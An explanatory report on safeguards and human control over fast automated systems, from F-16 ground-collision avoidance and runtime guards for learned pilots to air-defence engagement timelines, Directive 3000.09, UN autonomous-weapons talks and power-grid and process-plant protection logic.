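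Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that combines an aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system.

For example, a jet might need such a recovery while diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s. In a 5 g pull, roughly 4 g is available to bend its path upwards, because gravity offsets the rest. The radius of the curve is *V*²/(4*g*), or about 1,600 m, and the jet loses about 470 m of height before it is level. If it first needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright, it loses another 265 m. The system must therefore act at least 735 m above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

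Acting two seconds earlier would add about 350 m of height, but it would also interrupt many safe dives. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack or bring the jet into an enemy's view. The developers therefore ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and then avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because the system can't prevent any if pilots switch it off. The limit on nuisance activations therefore sets the timing, and the system should act only after a competent pilot would already have started to recover.

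The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testing up to 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. This gives 95% confidence that, under conditions like those in the tests, fewer than about one in 560 recoveries would fail.

In one case, the system rescued a student pilot from an Arizona training squadron who lost consciousness in a high-g manoeuvre. The blog Fighter Sweep reports that it took over at 8,760 feet (2,670 m) and 652 knots (335 m/s). In a vertical dive at that speed, the jet would have hit the ground in 8 seconds. The student woke during the recovery and pulled harder. Edwards AFB quotes an officer who believes the system could have saved a test pilot and a photographer who died in such a crash in 2001, before it was available.

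Lockheed Martin reports that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the highest published count. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, and Lockheed Martin's text refers to a 2020 installation as upcoming, so the current total may be higher. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. That estimate comes from one of the system's developers, but the rescues leave little doubt that the system works.

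### Guarding a learned pilot

The same idea can protect an aircraft when machine-learning software is flying it. The main test aircraft for this is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft or fly under computer control. In 2023, machine-learning software flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A who could take over.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues used the same jet to test a guard that takes control gradually. Auto GCAS is either off or in command, whereas this guard mixes the pilot's command with a backup command:

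command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*).

*h* is the smallest safety margin the jet would have if it flew the backup manoeuvre from now on, and *β* sets how close to a limit the jet gets before the guard begins to act. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When no margin is left, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control.

For example, the pilot might command a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a virtual fence while the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. The jet still rolls towards the fence at 10 degrees per second when *λ* = 0.5, but rolls away at 14 degrees per second when *λ* = 0.9.

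The guard passed all 14 test points over five flights. It kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb or dive through the limits. It also kept the jet inside the fence while the pilot repeatedly steered toward its boundary.

The tests also revealed weaknesses. The load on the jet exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the guard limited only the commanded load, and the jet's response overshot the command. Near the lower altitude limit, the jet bobbed as control shifted between the pilot and the guard. A stronger guard would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control.

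The mathematical guarantee covers a simplified aircraft that flies in still air, and the guard does not control airspeed. In some tests, the jet lost speed rapidly. This could be serious, because an aeroplane that the guard holds above a minimum height could still slow until it stalls and falls below that height. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

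A human pilot flew all the tests, so they don't show how well the guard would work with a learned controller, which might switch between extreme commands many times a second. But a pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits is a demanding test, and the guard doesn't require information about the source of the commands. Singletary also runs a company that develops such safety software, so independent tests would be valuable.

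*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets, which are safeguards around a neural network, as a way to certify the network for use. The work it draws on includes networks that advise aircraft on avoiding each other. Like any runtime monitor, a safety net must still detect danger early enough for an aircraft to turn or climb away.

### What regulators ask of uncrewed aircraft

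European rules require many classes of small drone to respond predictably when they lose their control link. The drone must either regain the link or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. Some drones built for riskier flights also need a termination system, independent of the autopilot, that forces the drone down and prevents it from flying on horizontally under power.

For many other flights, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The operator defines the space where the drone will normally fly, a surrounding space for contingencies such as a return flight, and a buffer on the ground in case it comes down outside both. The operator must then show that the drone is sufficiently unlikely to leave this space, and the requirements are stricter if more people are nearby.

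A common starting rule sets the width of the ground buffer equal to the drone's flying height. The drone that cut its motors at 120 m would get a 120 m buffer but could land 150 m ahead. A parachute descent in a strong wind would need twice the buffer. Operators therefore have to calculate the buffer from the fallback their drone will use.

The general US rule for small drones specifies less about the equipment and requires the pilot to ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard if they lose control of it for any reason. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a broader rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) advises manufacturers to prepare to follow industry standards that the FAA accepts, so much of the detail on fallback may appear in those standards.

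The FAA missed the April 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule has been under regulatory review since 10 July and that Congress set a separate deadline of 7 December for the FAA to issue it. The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. If such an aircraft failed to give way, a drone that had lost its link would have to avoid it without help from its remote pilot. The US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for this kind of communication and collision avoidance. Until a final rule takes effect, operators generally need individual waivers or exemptions to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

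## Halting weapons that engage in seconds

A drone that loses its radio link often has minutes to fly home or find somewhere to land. An air-defence crew may have less than half a minute to identify an incoming missile and fire at it, and may be unable to call back a weapon after launch.

### What can still be stopped, and until when

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from choosing the target to the explosion. The table shows the stages for a missile with an explosive warhead.

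| Stage | What happens | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | A person or computer picks a target, such as one track on a radar screen | Cancelling the choice |
| Release | The weapon leaves its launcher | An order not to fire, until the motor ignites |
| Arming | The fuze becomes able to set off the warhead | Usually nothing, because few fuzes can return to safe |
| Flight | The weapon steers towards the target | A command to turn away or self-destruct, if the weapon can receive one |
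| Detonation | The warhead explodes | Nothing |

The fuze is the part of a weapon that comes closest to a fail-safe design. US design rules generally require at least two independent locks to keep it from arming, each released by a different physical effect of launch, such as acceleration or spin. A shell that falls off a lorry therefore stays unarmed. Once the fuze has armed, failing to explode is no longer safe, because someone who picks up the shell years later can be killed.

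Air-defence crews have separate orders for stopping before and after launch. "Cease engagement" ends the firing sequence against a target, but missiles already in flight continue towards it. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to keep missiles in flight from reaching the target, if the equipment allows it.

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that protects ships, fires about 75 rounds a second. The crew can stop the gun at any time, but they cannot recall rounds already fired. If the rounds average 1,000 m/s and the target is 1.5 km away, about 110 are in the air by the time the first one reaches the target.

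An interceptor missile can be stopped after launch only if it has a suitable radio link. Some types receive commands from the ground throughout their flight, and the crew can order them to self-destruct. Others rely on their own seeker after launch, so the last chance to stop them is before the motor ignites.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until it or its operator finds a target. It gives people the most time to intervene, and some models let the operator call off an attack even during the final dive. Suppose one dives at 45 degrees and 50 m/s and can pull out at 3 g. It loses about 37 m of height in the pull-out, plus 18 m if the command takes half a second to arrive, so the operator must send the command at least 1.6 seconds before impact. The operator can't call off the attack if the link is jammed.

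### A time budget for a fast missile

Suppose a supersonic missile flies towards a ship at 700 m/s, 5 m above the sea, and the ship's radar is 20 m above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 4.1 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.5 km away, so the ship has at most 39 seconds to respond.

The ship's system needs 4 seconds to confirm and classify the track and 3 seconds to prepare an interceptor. The interceptor averages 800 m/s and must hit the missile at least 4 km from the ship. If it misses, the crew needs 3 seconds to notice and launch another. These figures are illustrative.

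| Event | Missile's distance | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile | 27.5 km | 39 s |
| System has classified the track | 24.7 km | 35 s |
| Interceptor is ready | 22.6 km | 32 s |
| Latest launch that leaves time for a second attempt | 18.0 km | 26 s |
| Latest launch for a single attempt | 7.5 km | 11 s |
| Latest interception | 4.0 km | 6 s |
| Close-in gun must open fire to hit at 1.5 km | 2.6 km | 4 s |

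If the crew accepts having only one attempt, it has about 22 seconds to decide, but it has less than 7 if it wants time for a second. If waves and rain hide the missile until it is 15 km away, the crew has less than 4 seconds to decide, even with only one attempt. Four missiles arriving together would use nearly all of the 22 seconds if the crew spent five seconds on each.

A slower missile, travelling at 300 m/s, would give the crew over a minute to decide on a single attempt. A rule about human control that works against one missile may therefore be useless against another, even on the same ship.

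Naval guns that engage in seconds leave the crew almost no time for a separate decision to fire. Navies therefore give these guns an automatic mode, and the important human decision is when to switch it on. Crews do so when they expect an attack.

### When holding fire lets the missile through

In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby, and the crew did not fire at either missile.

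A fault can leave a weapon inactive, just as a dead stop would. In February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to a small rounding error in how the software calculated time. After the battery had run for about 100 hours, the error had grown to a third of a second, and the system looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its true position.

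The opposite error is to shoot down a friendly aircraft. A crew that wants to minimise the expected harm has to weigh these two errors against each other. Let

- *F* be the harm from firing at a friendly aircraft,
- *M* the harm from a missile that gets through,
- *k* the probability that firing stops a missile,
- *r* the number of friendly aircraft for every enemy missile,
- *L* the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier the radar data are if the track is a missile than if it is a friendly aircraft.

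The odds that the track is a missile are then *L*/*r*, and firing does less expected harm than waiting if

*L* > *rF*/(*kM*).

Suppose a missile would kill 20 people and firing stops it 80% of the time. If we count only deaths, the evidence must be this strong:

| Friendly aircraft at risk | 4,000 friendly aircraft per missile | 10 friendly aircraft per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Military jet with a crew of 2 | 500 | 1.25 |
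| Airliner with 300 people aboard | 75,000 | 188 |

A fast track that heads straight for the battery and doesn't identify itself might have a strength of 100. That strength justifies firing during a heavy attack if the only friendly aircraft nearby are two-seat jets, but not on a quiet day or if the track could be an airliner.

Commanders adjust the threshold for firing by setting a weapons control status, so crews don't calculate it themselves. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. This works only if the status matches the threat and the exception for self-defence isn't too wide.

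Delay also carries risk when officials approve new weapons. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. The military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo does not change the rules for individual engagements.

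### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and the inquiries describe two different failures of human control.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the summary of the British board of inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado did not reply to the battery's electronic query, probably because its identification equipment had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had poor information about other air traffic. They believed the jet was a missile coming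 for them and fired in self-defence.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to press a button, which should have been long enough. But they had little information to question the computer with, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It also criticised training that focused on generic threats instead of on recognising false alarms.

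On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command found that Patriot personnel had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If that account is right, a human order caused the launch even though nobody had decided to fire.

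The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its 2005 report described the operating procedure as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile. Crews therefore needed much stronger evidence that a target was hostile than they would have in a heavy attack. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the displays and training.

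### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but its operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A gun in automatic mode with a sailor watching its screen is operator-supervised, although the directive does not state how many seconds the sailor must have to intervene.

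All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also complete engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

For a loitering munition, this could mean 20 minutes of searching within a 5 km square. If it finds no target in that time, it must abort or request an extension. An interceptor that loses its target 3 seconds before expected impact has no time to request human input, so it can only end the engagement.

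The directive defines failure to include human error, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations as well as broken parts. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, and rules out achieving the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets".

Several safeguards are meant to prevent unintended engagements:

- Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt, and look for unexpected behaviour.
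- After a software change, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features.
- Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.
- Operators must have clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The design must include protection against tampering and cyberattacks.

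Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against time-critical or mass attacks don't need these approvals if they target only objects, not people, but they still need testing and a legal review.

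The exemption is reasonable for a gun that fires at sea-skimming missiles, because little else flies like them. It is harder to justify where friendly aircraft use the same airspace as missiles. The battery that shot down the Tornado was defending itself under a crew's supervision, so a similar system would probably be exempt today.

The policy can also be hard to enforce. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, including weapons and other tools. Three did not know whether their project would be monitored continuously after deployment, though some projects were at an early stage. The survey tested the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, not the directive, but the directive requires a monitoring regime before a weapon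 that needs senior approval enters service.

Another weakness is that the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can depend on orders alone. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy. A new order could remove the human decision without changing the hardware.

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the defence secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and must review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy.

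### Hazard analysis for weapon software

Directive 3000.09 relies on MIL-STD-882E for the details of system safety. The standard sets out the US military's usual method for managing hazards. Edition E dates from 2012, and the Pentagon amended it in September 2023.

Engineers first list the hazards, such as "the system fires at a friendly aircraft", and rate each for severity and probability. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, which includes any death, and probability runs from frequent to improbable. A catastrophic hazard that is "remote", meaning unlikely but possible during a weapon's life, counts as a serious risk. The engineers then try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they reduce it by changing the design or adding safety devices, and they rely on warnings and training only as a last resort. An official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk, and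 the team keeps tracking it while the weapon is in use.

This method is harder to apply to software because there is no good way to calculate how often a program will contain a particular mistake. The standard instead requires assessing how much control the software has.

| Software control category | What the software does | Required analysis if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of safe intervention before an accident | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
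| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or requires an immediate response from an operator | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with independent backups | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential | Provides information for decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | Requirements and architecture |
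| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety-related hardware | No safety-specific analysis |

Categories 1 to 4 also require safety-specific testing. The classification depends on whether intervention is possible in practice, so it helps judge a human veto. If a weapon fires unless someone objects within 4 seconds, and nobody can assess the target that quickly, its software belongs in category 1. Classifying it as category 2 would not reduce the required analysis, because both categories apply the strictest treatment to any failure that could kill. But a developer who adds a confirmation button might argue for category 3, in which the standard no longer requires analysis of the code. If the operator always presses the button, the weapon would get less scrutiny without being any safer.

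Britain's equivalent policy for AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published its first part in November 2024. It covers military AI generally, including in weapons, and how people and AI work together. It requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI, assess ethical risks, and manage safety and testing throughout a system's life. British policy calls for "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American "appropriate levels", this wording allows for different weapons but doesn't specify how much control is necessary.

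The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. A person detector in a factory robot may therefore be subject to strict EU rules that do not apply to a target detector in a missile.

### Human control at machine speed

Supporters of supervised automation argue that people exercise control mainly before an engagement, when they decide where to place the weapon, which kinds of target it may attack and when to switch it on. If a ship's gun fires only at objects that approach at more than 200 m/s and less than 50 m above the sea, an operator adds little by confirming each shot, and the delay may lead to deaths on the ship.

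People also make mistakes under pressure. In July 1988, after a decision made within minutes, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

The US military seems to be moving further towards having people supervise AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisions AI systems initiating actions while people monitor them. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets on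 its own.

Opponents argue that a supervisor who has only a few seconds to decide can only accept the computer's judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the laws of war, called in 2021 for "timely intervention and deactivation" as a condition for using autonomous weapons. A veto that expires before the supervisor can understand the situation would not meet that condition. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

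People can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, but they need much longer to understand an unfamiliar situation. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over from an automated car, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Taking hold of a steering wheel is simpler than deciding whether a radar track is a missile or an airliner. A crew with 7 seconds to respond might have ample time to press a button but only a few seconds to look for contrary evidence.

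Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice when other information contradicts it, makes a short window even less useful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that failed to point out certain events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although their instruments showed it was wrong.

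Laboratory findings from students may not apply to trained air-defence crews, and over-reliance on automated advice varies between people. In a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice in an aircraft identification task. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off with more knowledge. Training can therefore help, but the Patriot crews' training made the problem worse because it taught them to trust the system.

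The critics are right that a veto of a few seconds is weak protection against a wrong classification. But more time alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the weapon's crew also needed a better picture of the air traffic. Preset limits are a better safeguard when the weapon can recognise its targets by simple measurements and when few people or friendly aircraft are nearby. They don't work well for attacks on people, because a limit on speed or area cannot be used to tell fighting soldiers from surrendering ones.

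The two sides' proposals partly overlap. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects are too unpredictable, but it would allow others with limits on their targets, area, duration and scale of use. Directive 3000.09 already requires limits on time and area. The two sides still disagree mainly about targeting people, and about whether such limits should be legally binding or governments should be free to change them.

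### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed that disagreement for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In 2023, the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the result would be a treaty.

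The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. The text recognises that human judgement and control are needed to comply with the laws of war. However, Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, which draws on reporting by *The Washington Post* and Human Rights Watch, says the US and Russia pushed to weaken several safeguards. The final text no longer mentions how predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable these weapons must be. A requirement for human control is hard to check without such terms, because a supervisor can only intervene usefully if the weapon's normal behaviour is predictable enough for them to recognise when something is wrong.

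The experts' report went to a review conference in Geneva that began on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate them. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so the talks continued informally.

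On 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under the laws of war, and a group of experts will report in 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war can prohibit and which they can regulate. The rules could be binding or optional.

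WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it more pessimistically. The ICRC regretted the result. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds argues in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is an ethical problem that better technology cannot fix. On this view, a faster or more accurate veto would not make attacks on people acceptable.

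About 100 countries support binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). Either number would be a majority of the world's countries, but a majority cannot overrule Russia or the United States in these talks.

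Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the UN process. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that countries frustrated by slow progress on landmines did this and created the Ottawa Convention. The United States did not ratify that treaty, though over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not need the consent of countries that oppose it, but it would bind only the countries that join.

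## Power grids, plants and networks that trip in milliseconds

The crew of a naval gun may have a few seconds to intervene, but when a power line short-circuits, protective equipment often disconnects it in less than a tenth of a second, before anyone in the control room knows about the fault.

### From short circuit to open breaker

A short circuit, or fault, gives current an unintended path, such as an arc from a line to the ground. As FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2012) explains, a protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency. If the readings indicate a fault, the relay signals a circuit breaker to disconnect that part of the grid.

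On 4 February 2020, one conductor of a 220 kV line in Namibia short-circuited to the ground. Shanyata, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Ultra-High-Speed Line Protection, Traveling-Wave Fault Locating, and Circuit Breaker Reignition*, published recordings of the event. The line runs for 113.6 km between the Omburu and Khan substations, and the fault was about 22 km from Omburu. Each end of the line cleared it as follows:

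1. **Measurement.** The relay compares voltage with current to calculate the impedance, which grows with the distance to the fault. The whole line has an impedance of about 47 ohms, so a fault 22 km away corresponds to about 9 ohms.
2. **Decision.** The relay trips at once if the impedance is below 80% of the line's total, or about 38 ohms. The missing 20% keeps it from tripping for a fault just beyond the far substation, which other relays should clear.
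3. **Trip message.** The relay sends a current to the breaker's trip coil. It can also signal the relay at the other end of the line.
4. **Breaker opening.** The contacts separate, but an arc carries the current until it next passes through zero. At 50 Hz, this happens every 10 ms.

| Stage | Omburu | Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and decision | 13.9 ms | 35.0 ms |
| Trip signal and breaker opening | 63.0 ms | 23.7 ms |
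| Total | 76.9 ms | 58.7 ms |

Omburu had an older, oil-filled breaker, and its arc reignited once, which added about 10 ms. The relay at Khan probably took longer because the fault lay almost exactly at its 80% limit.

Each relay tripped without help from the other. For a fault 5 km from Khan, the Omburu relay on its own would have waited 400 ms, because it would have measured 96% of the line's impedance, which it cannot reliably distinguish from the reading for a fault beyond Khan. To avoid this delay, each relay sends the other a permission signal when it detects a fault in the direction of the line, and trips if it also receives one. Light crosses 114 km of optical fibre in about 0.6 ms. In tests described in *Design and Implementation of POTT Protection Scheme Using IEC-61850*, the relays at the two ends tripped within 2.9 ms of each other.

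A delay of 400 ms could destabilise the grid. During a nearby fault, a generator can deliver little power, but its turbine keeps driving it, so its rotor speeds up and moves ahead of the rest of the grid. If the generator delivers no power at all, the rotor's lead grows by

½*αt*²,

where *t* is the duration of the fault and *α* is about 2,000 degrees per second squared for a typical heavily loaded machine. The rotor gains 6 degrees in 77 ms but 160 degrees in 400 ms. After the fault, the grid has to absorb the extra energy to pull the rotor back. If the rotor started 30 degrees ahead and the grid is as strong as before, this works only up to a lead of about 80 degrees, which the rotor reaches after 0.22 s. Beyond that, the generator loses synchronism.

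Engineers call this limit the critical clearing time. For the Namibian line, it is 240 ms. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, gives 150 ms as the most common fault clearing time in Europe. An example generator in its *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017) has a critical clearing time of 203 ms, but only 127 ms if the surrounding grid is weak, in which case clearing a fault in 150 ms would be too slow.

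The limit also has to leave time for a backup. If a breaker in Namibia sticks, a timer runs for 120 ms and then triggers the surrounding breakers to open. Given the relay times above, that leaves them 106 ms at Omburu and 85 ms at Khan. Newer relays that were only monitoring the line detected the fault in about 1 ms. They would have cut the total to about 25 ms at Khan, but only to 64 ms at Omburu, where the breaker is slow. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes these relays.

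### Why relays use fixed logic

A strong reason not to use a learned relay is that relays have to work together. Engineers choose their limits and delays so that the breakers nearest a fault open first and the others wait. They can calculate in advance which relay will act for a given fault. If retraining changed one relay's behaviour, they would have to check its neighbours again. Faults on any one line are also rare, so gathering enough evidence about a learned relay would take years. Speed is a weaker objection, because a small neural network can run in under a millisecond.

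Solar and wind plants connected through inverters supply much less current to a fault than rotating generators do, so fixed logic with settings chosen for an older grid may miss faults or misjudge their location. Researchers are therefore testing learned classifiers, but engineers can also use computers to improve the settings and leave each trip decision to the fixed logic.

ENTSO-E describes a scheme in France that already separates tripping generators from deciding when the tripping device should be armed. If two particular lines fail while one area is exporting a lot of power, that area could lose synchronism. A fixed automatic device detects the failures and trips one or two generators about 100 km away in less than 200 ms. To limit needless trips, operators arm the device only when exports exceed a threshold, which they recalculate every week. AI could help with that calculation without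 being in the trip path, although a threshold set too high would leave the device disarmed when the area needed it.

### Stopping a process plant

Chemical plants and refineries have more time than power lines, but their stops also rely on simple logic. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, sets requirements for safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit.

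Suppose a reactor normally runs at 10 bar, and an ordinary control system adjusts its feed valve. At 15 bar, the safety system takes over. A pressure sensor sends its reading to a logic solver, a computer that compares it with the limit. The logic solver then releases the air that holds a shut-off valve open, and a spring closes the valve. Suppose the sensor takes 0.5 s, the logic solver 0.2 s and the valve 4 s. If the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second during those 4.7 s, it peaks at about 17.4 bar. The vessel must withstand that pressure with a margin.

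The safety system should have its own sensor, computer and valve. If it shared a sensor with the control system and that sensor stuck at 9 bar, the controller would keep adding feed and the safety system would not react. Designers should also choose the safe state carefully, because stopping the feed usually makes a reactor safer, but stopping its cooling water may cause an explosion.

Keeping a safety system separate does not protect it from an attacker who can reach it. In 2017, attackers installed the Triton malware on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down when a check between redundant processors failed. The fail-safe design worked, but it was triggered by the attackers' mistake, without which they might have disabled the protection unnoticed.

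#### Two out of three

A single sensor can miss a dangerous pressure or report one that doesn't exist. Many plants therefore install three and trip when at least two report a high pressure. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real high pressure and a 1% chance of falsely reporting one, and the sensors fail independently. For either kind of error, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

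3*p*² − 2*p*³, with *p* = 0.01.

| Arrangement | Missed trip | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, engineers can reduce either missed shutdowns or false shutdowns, but only by roughly doubling the other. Two-out-of-three voting, which shuts the plant down when at least two of three sensors detect a dangerous condition, makes both errors about 34 times rarer than with a single sensor. It also lets the plant keep running while a technician repairs one sensor.

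The calculation fails if one cause disables several sensors. A technician might calibrate all three wrongly, or the sensors might share a pipe that freezes. Suppose 5% of failures affect all three at once. These shared failures alone cause a missed trip in 0.05% of cases, raising the total from 0.03% to about 0.08%. The improvement over a single sensor falls from a factor of 34 to 13. A fourth identical sensor would barely help, because the 0.05% would remain. Using a different type of sensor on a separate pipe would help more.

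Voting on sensors also doesn't make the valve more reliable. If a single shut-off valve sticks 2% of the time, the whole system fails at least that often. With two valves in series, both stick only 0.04% of the time if they fail independently, but the plant then stops whenever either one closes by mistake.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, protection systems disconnected many Spanish power plants within seconds of each other, and the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. It was the first blackout of this kind in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

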